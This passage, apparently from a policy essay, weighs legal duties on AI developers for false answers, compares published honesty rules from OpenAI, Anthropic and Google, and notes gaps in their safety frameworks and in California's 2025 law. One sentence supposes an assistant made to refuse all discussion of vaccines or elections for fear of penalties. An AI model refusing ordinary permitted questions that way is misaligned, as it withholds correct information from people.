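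One objection is that such a duty would restrict free expression. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honors, and the justices in the majority worried about giving the government broad power to punish falsehoods. A developer afraid of penalties might also make its assistant refuse to discuss vaccines or elections, so people would lose correct answers along with false ones. Defenders can reply that the duty regulates a commercial product, not a citizen's opinions. The Munich court took a similar view, describing AI search as mainly a business activity and its output as the result of an algorithm, not anyone's conviction, though American courts may not agree.

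The harder problem is who would decide what is true. Regulators can easily check a tax deadline, but an official standard on the causes of a war or the likely effects of a new policy could become a tool for censorship. Even an honest regulator could enforce a scientific consensus that later proves wrong. Democratic participation is more useful for choosing which errors matter most and how cautious an assistant should be than for settling facts, since a majority can be mistaken about them.

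A narrower legal duty could require developers to measure errors on questions with well-established answers, publish the results and correct serious mistakes once someone reports them. It would not cover every misleading answer, but regulators could enforce it without ruling on political disputes.

### Developers' rules on honesty

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all publish rules on how their assistants should behave, and each approaches false statements differently.

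Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should not mislead users by default, and should express uncertainty when it matters. The first version, from May 2024, ranked possible answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This is the right order for reducing false beliefs, but it doesn't specify how confident a model must be to answer rather than decline.

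Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, including with white lies that many people consider harmless. Claude should also be "calibrated", expressing no more and no less confidence than it has. The constitution notes that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

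A ban on lying does not cover honest mistakes, so the rule on calibration matters more for ordinary errors. However, models' overconfidence makes that rule hard to meet.

Google's guidelines for the Gemini app focus instead on consequences. Gemini should not produce factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, such as medical claims that conflict with scientific consensus. This rule applies to mistakes as well as lies, and corresponds most closely to severity in the harm formula. The guidelines cover minor errors less, though these could add up to a lot of harm.

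All three sets of rules describe goals, and none commits the company to a maximum error rate. OpenAI has published error rates in some of its safety reports, but publishing them does not commit it to staying below a limit.

### Developers' safety frameworks

The same companies have separate frameworks for severe risks, which set out when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as a tracked risk, alongside others such as cyberattacks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories and said it would handle the problem through its Model Spec and usage policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and AI that can automate AI research.

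Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold applies to models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. Of the three, this policy comes closest to covering widespread false belief, but it addresses only misuse of a model's persuasive ability. A model could accidentally give wrong answers to millions of people and still remain below the threshold.

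California's 2025 law on frontier AI has a similar gap. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these partly by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The 1,460 deaths a year in the earlier example would not count if they occurred one at a time.
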